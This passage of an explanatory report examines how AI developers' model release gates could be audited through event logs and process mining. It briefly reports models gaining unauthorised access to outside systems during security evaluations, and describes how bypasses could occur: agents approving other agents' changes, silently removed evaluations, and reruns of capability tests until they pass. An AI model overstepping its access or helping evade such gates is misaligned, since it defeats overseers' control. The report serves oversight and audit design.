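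*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms on which Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

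Those terms are better for a compliance reviewer than the ones Jurkovic and colleagues worked under, and probably better than those of the research-acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Access to internal tools could in principle include the model registry and the deployment pipeline, but permission to look things up in a tool may not include permission to export a year of events for analysis. A reviewer who wants to run conformance checking should ask for the export explicitly.

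For companies that will not give outside auditors a desk in their offices, Brundage and colleagues describe more restrictive arrangements, several of which come from company mergers. A *clean room* is a physical room or isolated computing environment where reviewers can analyse sensitive records without taking them away. Members of a *clean team* may see confidential information because they take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Auditors can also work on monitored devices, or divide the material so that no one auditor sees everything.

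Event logs are fairly well suited to a clean room because the analyst can bring in the normative model, run the comparison there, and leave with a list of deviations that contains no model weights or training methods. But the company should not choose which rows go into the log. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs as one protection against selective disclosure, and they want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

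The reviewer's independence also matters. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor may expect future work to depend on favourable findings. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its acceleration assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but it did accept free use of the company's models for the work. Even an unpaid reviewer could feel some pressure if it depends on a developer's goodwill for continued access.

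### Employee privacy

Release records also show how individual employees work, including who approved a model at 11 p.m., who made mistakes and who took a week to answer a ticket. The more a reviewer relies on chat and email to reconstruct a judgement, the more private material the review is likely to include. Level 3 auditors would have continuous access to internal communications about safety and security, and separating those from colleagues' other messages would take some care.

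Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets. In the European Union, records about identifiable employees are personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis for mining them. A narrow purpose, such as checking release gates, is easier to defend than a general search of staff activity. The developer can also restrict the log to release events and keep managers from using it to measure individual performance.

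Replacing names with consistent codes also helps. The software can still check that the approver and author differ by comparing their codes. Checking whether the approver had the authority to sign also requires each person's role, and if the company has only one safety officer, their role identifies them despite the code. A reasonable compromise might be to run the checks on coded data and reveal names only for releases that need an interview.

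Privacy also matters for people who report a bypass. Brundage and colleagues include protected whistleblowing channels among their safeguards against companies that withhold information. An engineer who saw a colleague deploy a model from a private script may be the only source of evidence, since the script might have left no record the analyst can see. The developer should keep such reports out of the ticketing system that release teams use, where an administrator could work out from the timestamps who made a report.

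### What interviews miss

Critics of relying on human review reply that interviews are also samples. Suppose three people in a company of 1,000 know about a bypass. Interviews with fifteen randomly chosen staff would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers would choose more sensibly. If they knew that all three people worked in a 60-person release group and chose their fifteen interviewees from it, the chance would rise to 59%. If they had a log of who changed the feature flag, they could start with that person.

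People also forget, and sometimes nobody knew in the first place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security evaluations. An evaluation environment that should have been isolated was connected to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, so interviewing staff in the spring would presumably not have revealed it.

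Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across the missing set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

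These records covered model behaviour during tests, not releases, but the episode is still useful evidence about combining the two methods. The first search was thorough within its scope, but that scope was too narrow, and Anthropic discovered this only because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer. The reviewer could not have provided the later assurance about the other 481 million transcripts, because no team of people could have read them.

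A compliance review could combine the methods. The analyst runs conformance checking on all 40 releases and finds, say, three with a missing or late gate. The reviewers then investigate those three and a few chosen at random from the other 37, because a release with a perfect trace may still have been reviewed carelessly.

For R-17, the reviewers could use the log to ask specific questions about the missing review and the late sign-off. If the officer remembers approving the model in a meeting on 11 March, the day before deployment began, the reviewers can look for the calendar entry and the minutes, and ask other attendees which results they had seen. They would do best to ask soon, since few people can reliably recall in January what they read before a meeting the previous March.

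## Can the records of one release be joined?

To ask about R-17's missing safety review, reviewers first need to know which records belong to R-17. The company's systems don't use that label. The experiment tracker uses a run number, the model registry a version, the ticketing system a ticket number and the deployment pipeline a job number. Somebody has to work out that all four refer to the same release.

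The three approaches differ on how to join the records of one release. With process mining, an analyst connects them afterwards, much as Vienna's auditors connected orders with invoices. With enforcement, the pipeline writes the same artifact digest into every record as it runs, which leaves little to match later. Proponents of human review can point out that some connections are known only to the people involved. "OK to ship Tuesday's checkpoint" is clear to the two people who discussed it, but software can't identify which file it refers to.

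### What each system has to supply

A complete log of releases draws on about seven kinds of system. For each event, the analyst needs to know what happened, to which object, who did it and when.

| System | Events | Identifiers | Actor | Easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Change proposed, approved, merged | Commit hash, change number | Author, approver, person who merged | Who approved, as opposed to who was asked to |
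| CI/CD pipeline | Run and job started, finished | Run number, attempt number, commit hash | Account that triggered the run | Earlier attempts |
| Evaluation jobs | Evaluation started, finished | Digest of the weights, version of the tests | Account that ran the tests | Tests that someone ran by hand |
| Model registry | Version registered, status changed | Version number, digest | Account that made the change | Earlier statuses |
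| Ticketing system | Review opened, review closed, sign-off given | Ticket number, digest | Reviewers, safety officer | Which file the ticket was about |
| Deployment pipeline | Rollout started, widened, reversed | Digest, prompt version, filter version | Account that started the rollout | Deployments from a private script |
| Serving system | Model loaded, model removed, feature flag changed | The same three, plus which users got them | Account that changed the flag | Versions that ran only briefly |

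The records also have to last until the audit. Suppose a policy accepts evaluations up to 90 days old, and the company audits each year's releases by the end of the following March. A release on 1 January 2026 could rely on an evaluation from early October 2025, and the auditor might not look for that evaluation until March 2027. The company would have to keep the record for about 18 months, but GitHub keeps check results for only 400 days.

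Code repositories and pipelines are probably the easiest systems to join. *A Process Mining-Based System For The Analysis and Prediction of Software Development* (Dorado, Folgueira and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeSight, which predicts whether code changes will meet their deadlines. CodeSight collects GitHub's records of pull requests (proposed changes), their commits and their pipeline runs. All three contain commit hashes, so CodeSight can connect them with little guesswork. Dorado and colleagues tested it on their own company's code and obtained 835 cases, which followed 271 different paths.

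Their data would still not be enough to check a two-person rule. The reviewer field lists the people asked to review a change, and another field names the person who merged it, but neither shows who approved it. The log also stops at deployment to a development environment, before any user is involved. Dorado and colleagues say process mining has few practical applications in CI/CD because tools are fragmented and event data has no standard structure. They do cite some progress, including a case study of deployment pipelines, *Process mining software engineering practices* (Nogueira and Zenha Rela, 2024).

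Ready-made extraction tools can omit important events too. Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, used one to turn eight years of an open-source project's GitHub history into 21,488 events. The tool does not parse pull requests, where reviews happen. The researchers instead inferred each commit's purpose from its message, which worked for 1,721 of 2,765 commits (62%) in a project that follows a standard format for its commit messages. If a developer relies on engineers to type a ticket number into a text field, its records will probably have gaps as well.

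Tracing a release across seven systems requires six joins. If each join works for 95% of releases, and failures are independent, only about 74% of releases will have a complete trace, or roughly 29 of the 40 at the board member's company. The other 11 would appear to have skipped a step, even if every team had followed the policy.

### Why a release doesn't fit into one case

A traditional event log assigns each event to exactly one case. Nguyen, Bala and Mendling, in *Multi-Dimensional Process Analysis of Software Development Projects*, observe that a case is loosely defined in software data. Model releases have the same problem. In an invented week at a developer, ticket T-52 covers two sets of weights, A and B, and an engineer also deploys a third set, C, without a ticket.

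| Day | Event | Ticket | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Evaluate | T-52 | A |
| Tuesday | Sign off | T-52 | A and B |
| Wednesday | Deploy | T-52 | A |
| Thursday | Evaluate | T-52 | B |
| Friday | Deploy | T-52 | B |
| Friday | Deploy | None | C |

The safety officer signed off on B two days before anyone evaluated it, and C has no recorded evaluation or sign-off at all. Whether the analyst sees this depends on the choice of case:

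| Case | Resulting traces | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | T-52: evaluate, sign off, deploy, evaluate, deploy | B's early sign-off looks normal, and C disappears |
| Weights | A: evaluate, sign off, deploy<br>B: sign off, evaluate, deploy<br>C: deploy | One sign-off appears twice |

With the ticket as the case, every deployment follows a sign-off and the sign-off follows an evaluation, so the trace breaks no simple rule about order. It looks as if the team released one model, retested it and released it again. This mixing of separate histories is called *divergence*. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) gives a similar example from purchasing, in which several pickups and deliveries for one order get mixed up and falsely appear to be repeated work.

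C disappears because it has no ticket. *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023) calls this *deficiency*. It is the most dangerous of the three errors for finding bypasses, since a team that avoids the safety process may well avoid opening a ticket.

Using the weights as the case fixes both problems, but the analyst has to copy the sign-off into two traces. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (van der Aalst and Berti, 2020) calls this *convergence*. The duplication harms statistics more than checks of individual releases. For example, an officer who signed 20 tickets covering three models each would seem to have made 60 decisions. CodeSight's data has a similar problem. Each row pairs a pull request with one of its pipeline runs, so counting rows counts some pull requests several times.

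The analyst also has to decide what "weights" means. One training run can save hundreds of checkpoints under the same model name. If the analyst treats each model name as one case, an evaluation of checkpoint 180 will seem to cover checkpoint 200, which the company shipped. A new system prompt or filter doesn't change the weights, so it would not start a new case.

### Object-centric logs

In an *object-centric event log*, each event can belong to several objects, so there is no need to choose one case in advance. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) defines an exchange format for such logs. The older format, XES, became an IEEE standard in 2016 and assumes that each event belongs to one case.

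In OCEL 2.0, an event has a type and a timestamp, and links to any number of objects. Each link is a triple of an event, a *qualifier* that describes the object's role, and the object. For a deployment D-31 of the model R-18, whose weights have a digest beginning with 4c1e, the log might contain:

- (D-31, serves weights, 4c1e)
- (D-31, uses prompt, P-8)
- (D-31, uses filter, F-3)

OCEL can also link objects directly to one another, so a log can record that one file is a compressed copy of another. An object's attributes can change over time without losing their earlier values, so the log can show that a model's status was "candidate" on 3 June and "production" on 12 June. Events in OCEL have no duration, so a two-day evaluation needs one event for its start and one for its end.

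In the T-52 example, the sign-off stays a single event linked to both A and B, and the deployment of C stays in the log with no link to a ticket. The analyst can extract a trace for each set of weights to check the order of steps, or a trace for each ticket to study the safety officer's workload. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) calls the chosen object type a *viewpoint*. Berti and colleagues note that changing the viewpoint with a traditional log requires extracting the data from the source systems again.

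This structure also lets an analyst check whether a team evaluated the parts of a release together, which separate logs for models and prompts would not show. Suppose a team evaluated weights 4c1e with prompt P-7, and prompt P-8 with the previous model. Both 4c1e and P-8 have passed an evaluation, but nobody has tested them together. If evaluation events link to the weights, prompt and filter used, the analyst can search for an evaluation of the exact combination in D-31. The policy then has to specify which combinations need their own test, because even three models, four prompts and two filters make 24 combinations.

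According to *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024), more than ten process-mining tools and libraries use the OCEL format. They mostly use links between events and objects for conformance checking, and links between objects for filtering and querying. A check that traces a compressed model back to the original may therefore need a custom query, which is a modest amount of work for a developer with good records. But OCEL can't supply a link that no source system recorded, so the log still needs an identifier that several systems share.

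### The artifact digest as the joining key

The digest is the best candidate because it depends only on the contents of the file. Two systems that have never exchanged data will compute the same digest from the same weights if they use the same method. Names and version labels are less reliable because someone can reuse "final-v2" or point the label "latest" at a different file. A commit hash identifies the training code exactly, but the same code can produce many checkpoints.

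But people rarely type digests into tickets or meeting minutes. The simplest remedy is a sign-off form that takes the digest from the registry automatically and shows the officer the model's ordinary name beside it. When the officer signs off, the form creates a record that software can join to the records of the evaluation and the deployment. Sign-offs made before the company adopts the form will still need matching by name and date.

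Some ways of matching records are more reliable than others. *Process Mining on Distributed Data Sources* (2025) proposes methods that work on partial data from scattered sources and show data quality problems in the results. An analyst could apply this to releases by labelling each join as an exact digest match, a match on a name, or a guess from nearby timestamps. A missing sign-off is stronger evidence of divergence when all the other joins are exact.

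Any change to a file after its evaluation produces a new digest, as with the quantised copy of R-18. A quantised file at least has one parent and usually similar behaviour. Two other common changes are harder to account for:

- *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models. The new file has several parents, each possibly with its own evaluation, and none of those tests covered the mixture.
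- *Fine-tuning* leaves the new file with one parent, but its behaviour may differ a great deal, including on the dangerous tasks that the original evaluation tested.

The log should record every such change as an event, with the digests of the input and output files. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar digest in production can then trace it back to a file that somebody evaluated. How much retesting the new file needs depends on the change. A developer might reasonably accept a short retest after quantising but require the full test suite after fine-tuning.

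Comparing digests can also produce false mismatches and false matches. If an engineer saves identical weights in a different file layout, the digest changes although the model does not. A false match is worse, and can occur when a team fine-tunes a model by training a small *adapter*, an extra file that the server loads alongside the original weights. The original file keeps its digest, so the evaluation still seems to match, while users get a model that behaves differently. The serving system therefore has to record the adapter's digest too.

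### Working backwards from production

A log built from tickets starts with the releases that entered the safety process, which is the wrong place to look for releases that avoided it. The registry is a better starting point but misses prompt and filter changes. The analyst should start from what users actually received:

1. Collect from the serving systems every combination of weights, adapter, prompt and filters that reached any user, inside or outside the company, and when it first did so.
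2. Treat each new combination as a release.
3. Find the deployment or flag change that put it there.
4. Use the digests, and the chain of derived files where necessary, to find the evaluation, review and sign-off.
5. List every release for which a required step has no matching record.

In the example of ticket T-52, this procedure finds C immediately because C was running on a server. The analyst also does not have to sort through candidates that the company evaluated and abandoned, since those never reached users.

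The audit concerns the whole year, so it needs more than a list of what is running today. Each server can record an event whenever it loads or removes a model. This is better than saving such a list every hour, because a version that served users for 20 minutes at a random time would have only a one-in-three chance of being listed.

The method also depends on a complete list of servers. A research team might offer an unreleased model to 200 colleagues from its own machines, without telling the group that runs the main service. If the policy has a gate for internal use, this could bypass it, and the main serving log would not include that use. The analyst can look for such machines by comparing the list of official servers with the company's records of who is using its AI chips.

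### Deployment logs in practice

Few published studies have tested such joins on live deployment systems. In *A Case Study on Runtime Verification of a Continuous Deployment Process*, Ansai and Waga (2025) studied a system built around FluxCD, a tool that regularly checks a registry for new versions of an application and deploys them. Each version is a *container image*, a package that holds the application and everything it needs to run. They wanted to know how soon FluxCD detected a new image, because slow detection could delay a security fix.

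They had to prepare the data first. GitHub's registry did not provide a ready-made log of new images, so they set up a program to write one from GitHub's notifications. FluxCD's log had the image's name and version label inside a sentence of text. They then marked each entry in the two logs as a new image or a check by FluxCD, extracted the name and version label, and converted all the times to one format.

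The logs covered five days and had 12,758 entries, but only 12 of them recorded new images. FluxCD detected every new image within ten minutes, but not always within five. The five-minute test raised five alarms for only two images, because the software can report the same delay again at each later entry. Checking all five days took 360 milliseconds, so preparing a log of this size is likely to take far more effort than checking it.

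This shows that the logs of a registry and a deployment tool can be joined to check a time limit automatically. However, the check covered only delay, and the workflow required no approval. Ansai and Waga also counted an image as detected when FluxCD found its label, which happens before users receive the image. They joined the records by name and version label, not by digest. The labels contained what looks like a commit hash, which makes accidental reuse unlikely, but a developer checking safety gates would want to confirm that the file with that label had not changed.

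Some of this preparation would be unnecessary if every system sent its events to one place in a common form. In *Towards Process Mining on Kafka Event Streams*, Vidgof proposes using Kafka, software that passes messages between programs, both to run a process and to store its events for mining. The same data could then support live checks and a later audit. For model releases, the design would help most with systems that already send messages. A private script that copies weights to a server might send none, so the company would still have to compare the stream with what is in production.

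An analyst also needs to know which version of the pipeline a release went through. In *A Model-Driven Digital Twin for the Systematic Improvement of DevOps Pipelines*, Samoud, Aissat and colleagues (2026) built a *digital twin* for pipelines on GitLab, a platform similar to GitHub. The twin is a software model that stays up to date with the real pipeline. It stores each pipeline's definition, the file that lists its jobs, and links every run to the definition in force at the time. It identifies each definition by a hash of its contents, much as a digest identifies a set of weights.

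Samoud and colleagues applied the twin to three open-source projects. For one of them, the drawing program Inkscape, they collected 41 versions of the pipeline over 15 months. They compared a version with 15 jobs to one with 17, and the twin identified the two new jobs and the one that had changed. A developer could use the same comparison to find the day somebody removed a safety evaluation from the release pipeline. After the removal, every run might finish successfully because the evaluation could no longer fail.

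GitLab lets a team mark a job so that its failure does not stop the pipeline, so a run can succeed even if its evaluation fails. A team can also set a condition that leaves a job out of some runs. An evaluation that runs only when the weights change will appear in the pipeline definition but not in the run for a new prompt. The analyst therefore needs each job's result and can't rely on the overall result or the definition.

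Samoud and colleagues treat a job as an approval gate if a person has to start it. The run records they describe include each job's status, times and reason for failure, but not who started it, so an analyst would have to find that name elsewhere. The twin also does not yet represent definitions that reuse parts of other files. Many companies keep shared jobs in such files. If a safety evaluation were kept in one, someone could presumably weaken it without changing the hash of the release pipeline's own definition.

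### Clocks, overwritten results and expired records

Even when the analyst has joined the right records, their timestamps can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the ticketing system records a sign-off at 10:00:05 and a server records the deployment at 10:00:02. If the two clocks can differ by ten seconds, nobody can tell from the times which came first. The analyst should report an order only when the gap exceeds the possible clock difference, and otherwise mark the order as unresolved.

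Time zones cause larger errors. A sign-off at 09:30 UTC might appear as 11:30 in an export that uses local summer time, and would then seem to follow a deployment at 10:00 UTC. Converting everything to UTC solves this if the export states its time zone. Including the sign-off's ID in the deployment record is more robust. The deployment pipeline can't copy an ID that doesn't exist yet, so the order is clear without comparing clocks.

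Some systems also replace old results with new ones. When a pipeline run fails on GitHub, a developer can rerun it, which creates a new attempt of the same run. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures in GitHub pipelines, began with data that contained only the last attempt of each run. If that attempt succeeded, the data omitted the earlier failure. The researchers then retrieved 204,106 of the missing attempts from GitHub, from 147,638 runs.

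An evaluation that fails twice and passes on the third attempt could look like a single pass in such data. The reruns may be innocent, since Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which rerunning changed the outcome in about a third of cases, mostly because of unreliable tests and problems with outside services. But a team could also rerun a test of dangerous capabilities until chance produced an acceptable score. To tell these apart, the analyst needs every attempt, its score and any change to the settings between attempts. A registry that stores only a model's current status loses its history in the same way, and saving each change as a separate event prevents this.

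Old records also expire. Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman (2026), *Beyond the YAML File*, started with an existing dataset of 952 GitHub projects with histories of pipeline runs, but had to collect new data because of GitHub's retention policy. By then, 946 of the projects were still public and only 765 returned any runs. Expiry is a plausible reason for much of that gap, although some projects may have stopped using their pipelines.

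Khatami and colleagues also found that projects kept definition files for pipelines they had disabled or did not use. An auditor who finds a file named "safety-evaluation" in the repository therefore can't assume that the evaluation ever ran. If the run records have expired, the auditor can report that the company had defined the evaluation but not that the company ran it.

### When the recorded actor is an AI agent

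The actor field often names an account rather than a person. If twelve engineers deploy through "release-bot", every deployment has the same actor, and the analyst has to find out who started each job. One person can also have several identities. Nguyen and colleagues, in their analysis of GitHub data, kept commit authors separate from users who commented on issues. To check a two-person rule, the analyst has to link such records. Otherwise, Alice's approval of her own change could pass because one system calls her "Alice Wong" and another calls her "awong".

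AI agents make this harder. In an example log from Bala and colleagues, Bob writes a fix, Alice reviews and merges it, and a bot closes the issue a minute later. The bot only tidies up, so the two-person rule still works. Software teams now also use agents that write and review changes, and these can satisfy the rule "approver and author differ" in several ways:

| What happened | Recorded author | Recorded approver | Rule | People who read the change |
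|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent writes under her account, and Bob reads and approves | Alice | Bob | Passes | Bob |
| Alice's agent writes under its own account, and Alice reads and approves | Agent 1 | Alice | Passes | Alice |
| One agent writes and another approves | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Passes | Nobody |
| Alice's agent writes and Bob's agent approves, each under its owner's account | Alice | Bob | Passes | Nobody |

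The records in the first and last rows are identical, so no rule that compares account names can tell the two rows apart. Marking automated accounts helps only if agents have their own accounts. Bala and colleagues identify automated accounts from information the platform supplies, so their method would classify an agent working under Bob's account as Bob.

Two agents with separate accounts may not be independent either. If both run the same model with similar instructions, the reviewer is likely to miss some of the problems the writer missed. Their records should include the model version and the instructions as well as the account name.

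For each action, the log should also record whether a person or an agent performed it and which person was responsible for the agent. The rule can then require that different people be responsible for the writing and the approval, and that a human approve at the gates that need one. This would catch the cases in the second and third rows of the table if the same person was responsible for both the writing and the approval, and the case in the fourth if Bob's agent identified itself. To stop an agent from approving under Bob's name, the company could require him to confirm each sign-off by touching a physical security key.

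Analysts also have to keep automated activity in the data, although the usual practice is to remove it before they start. Khatami and colleagues excluded bot-triggered runs from part of their analysis, which reduced 258,300 runs to 213,640. This was sensible for a study of how developers use their pipelines, but at an AI developer where agents start deployments, the same filter could remove the releases that nobody had reviewed.

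## Does a deviation mean that a safety gate was bypassed?

A release with a missing step may have broken no rule, even when the analyst has joined every record correctly. The policy may not have required the step for that kind of change, someone with authority may have waived it, or the team may have done it in a meeting without recording it. People will stop investigating deviations if nearly all of them broke no rule, so a developer needs some idea of how many alarms will be real. Nobody has published that figure for model releases, and the closest evidence comes from code review.

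### Merge requests that skip the usual review

*On The Impact of Merge Request Deviations on Code Review Practices* (Kansab, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) studied about 26,700 merge requests (proposed code changes) from four teams at a networking software company. On the standard path, a developer submits a change, a reviewer comments, the developer revises it, and the reviewer approves it before it joins the main code. With help from company staff, the researchers labelled a random sample of 246 to 363 requests from each of the five groups in their results. The share of requests that deviated from the standard path ranged from 22.59% to 37.02% across the groups, with an average of about 28% when weighted by group size.

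The deviations fell into seven categories, most of them routine. The last column of the table below gives hypothetical cases in which such a deviation could still affect a safety gate.

| Category | Typical change | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Library update | New version number for a component | The new version weakens a filter |
| Build or configuration adjustment | Edited pipeline or environment settings | The edit removes a safety evaluation |
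| Code cleaning | Deletion of unused code | The deleted code was a safety check |
| Experimental or unfinished work | A draft nobody plans to merge | The draft is already running on an internal server |
| Revert | Return to an earlier version | The earlier version lacks a safety fix |
| Huge change | More than 10,000 lines or 500 commits | Nobody can review it line by line |
| Empty change | Nothing | Never |

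Library updates were the largest category in four of the five groups, at 36% to 39% of deviations. Between 94% and 96% of these updates had no comments, assigned reviewer or approval. Between 98% and 100% of build and configuration adjustments had no review activity. Kansab and colleagues think that these adjustments could often skip the process without harming code quality. That is plausible for ordinary software, but less so for an AI developer that ships system prompts as configuration changes.

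The researchers wanted to better predict how long reviews take, and removing the deviating requests significantly improved their models in about half of the comparisons. They did not look for requests that needed a review and never got one. They sorted requests by purpose, so the 37.02% measures the share of changes that arguably needed little review, not the number of bypasses.

They also found ordinary requests with no recorded review activity because colleagues in the same office had reviewed them in person. An analyst who flagged every request without comments would therefore flag some that had been properly reviewed. However, someone who skipped a review might also claim that it happened in person.

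Kansab and colleagues then trained language models to recognise the deviations. The better method needed only 15 labelled examples per category and was 79% to 91% accurate, depending on the group. Models trained on one group and tested on another were 54% to 72% accurate. A developer would therefore need to label its own examples, possibly for each team.

The method's precision was between 0.71 and 0.78, so roughly a quarter of the requests it labelled as deviations were not deviations. That error rate may be tolerable for predicting review times, but it is much worse in a filter for safety alarms, where each mistake could excuse a change that needed review. The models also relied on text that the change's author wrote, so an engineer might get a change excused by describing it as a library update.

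### How many alarms would be real

The numbers in this example are an illustration and not an estimate. Of 1,000 releases, 10 bypassed a safety gate and another 370 deviated harmlessly, about the rate in Kansab and colleagues' highest group. The software flags all 380. The share of alarms that are real is then:

10 / (10 + 370) = 2.6%

Investigators would clear 37 harmless releases for every bypass they found. If the developer added a filter that removed 90% of the harmless deviations and wrongly removed one bypass, 37 harmless releases and 9 bypasses would remain, so 9 of the 46 alarms, or about 20%, would be real. At two hours per alarm, the investigation time would fall from 760 hours to 92.

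That is a large improvement, but the lost bypass will be hard to find. It is one of 334 releases the filter discarded, and a reviewer who checks 30 of those at random has a 9% chance of picking it. The filter should therefore record the reason for each exclusion, and reviewers should sample more heavily from exclusions that rest only on the author's description.

Even with fewer harmless deviations, most alarms would be false, because bypasses are so rare in this example. Kansab and colleagues found a rate of 17.88% in a project at a second company and 10.69% in the open-source project Inkscape. At Inkscape's rate, only 10 of 117 unfiltered alarms, or just under 9%, would be real.

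For the board member's forty releases, the same assumptions give about 15 harmless deviations and a one-in-three chance of at least one bypass. Fifteen releases are few enough to review without a filter, so filters are mainly useful for small changes such as prompt edits.

Figures for merge requests may not hold for model releases. A major release gets far more attention than a library update, and several of the seven categories hardly apply to it. Drafts made up 31% of deviations in one group, and an analyst who starts from what users received would never see most of them. Both points suggest that releases would show fewer harmless deviations. But a release passes through more systems than a merge request does, and every failed join between their records can look like a skipped step. Small changes to a deployed model are probably the closest match to Kansab and colleagues' data. The number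 of real bypasses is even less certain, since the 1% in the example is invented.

### Turning policy sentences into rules

A better way to avoid false alarms is to put the exemptions into the normative model before running the check. This requires policy text precise enough to formalise. Some gates are easy to formalise. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), the Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind. If the forum records its approvals, software can check the rule that every model deployment needs its prior approval.

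Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is harder. It commits the company to a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The assessment tests whether the model is near a level of capability that could pose severe risks. In the notation of the declarative rules, where G means "at every point" and O means "at this point or earlier", the sentence becomes:

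G(first external deployment → O(assessment, same model))

A footnote allows exceptions. Google may skip the assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. An analyst who missed the footnote would flag every such test as a violation. The corrected rule is:

G(first external deployment → O(assessment, same model) or O(exception, same model))

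The rule is still useful because it requires one of two records. But the analyst needs to know which body is the "appropriate governance function", or anyone's note could count as an exception.

For later versions of a model, Google requires a further assessment only if two conditions hold. The version must have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and Google must believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A program cannot determine from an event log whether both conditions hold, but it can check that somebody decided this before deployment, and that an assessment followed if they decided that both did.

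Anthropic's scaling policy contains a sentence that looks easier, because it has a number in it. The company must publish a risk analysis "within 30 days of determining" that an internally deployed model could pose certain risks that significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. With F₃₀ for "within the next 30 days", the rule is:

G(determination → F₃₀ publication)

The time limit starts only when the company determines that the risks are significantly greater. Until then, even if the decision takes three months or never comes, the rule has no activation and passes vacuously. An analyst could also measure the time between internal deployment and the determination, though the policy sets no limit on it.

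The table separates what software can check from what people have to decide in these sentences and two similar ones.

| Policy wording | Software can check | People must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Google: assessment before "first external deployment" | Whether the assessment or an exception came first | What counts as a new frontier model |
| Google: "meaningful new capabilities" | Whether someone recorded a decision about this version | Whether the capabilities were meaningful |
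| Google: level of security "is adequate" | Whether someone recorded an assessment of it | Whether the security was good enough |
| Anthropic: "within 30 days of determining" | The number of days from determination to publication | Whether the determination came late |
| Anthropic: "promptly share" decisions with the Board | Whether the Board received them, and when | Whether that was prompt |

A well-drafted policy can contain words such as "adequate" and "material". Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. With such wording, however, a release can satisfy every rule the analyst managed to write and still violate the policy.

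Words about time are easier to handle. A developer could set a working limit for phrases like "promptly" or "as soon as practicable", such as five working days for "promptly". An analyst would then question a release on day six but not automatically record a finding, since the policy itself has no such limit. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer dated each judgement call about the policy's meaning and stored it with the policy, an analyst could apply the same interpretation to every release. It would also be harder to invent a convenient interpretation after an awkward release.

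### Rules that change during the year

A normative model can be accurate in March and wrong by May. Anthropic's policy had six versions in force at some point during 2026. They are listed with examples of requirements or changes that could alter the result of a check:

| Version | In force from | Requirement or change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
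| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with feedback from separate internal reviewers |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Changes to how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the choice of external reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
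| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff |

The February rewrite was the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. A deployment without the required safeguards would therefore have broken a fairly firm rule in January, but in March an analyst would have had to read the company's risk analysis to judge it.

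Smaller edits can cause false alarms too. Version 3.0 says that "separate internal reviewers" will give feedback on Risk Reports. Version 3.4 says only that the company will solicit comprehensive internal feedback. An analyst who still checked that the reviewers had not drafted the report would flag reports that comply with the current text. Checking the whole year against the version in force in December could instead hide a breach of a rule that the company has since relaxed.

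The developer should therefore record the version number of the policy that applied to each release. This can be ambiguous when the policy changes during a release. If an officer approved a model on 25 May under version 3.2 and the first users got it on 27 May under version 3.3, either version could apply. The developer should choose a rule for such cases in advance. Using the version in force on the date of first access is probably safest, because approvals can be dated in several ways.

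Other companies also revise their rules, though less often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI started rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI is writing a framework to codify this, which could put a safety gate in the middle of training. An event log that begins when the model enters the registry would not cover that gate.

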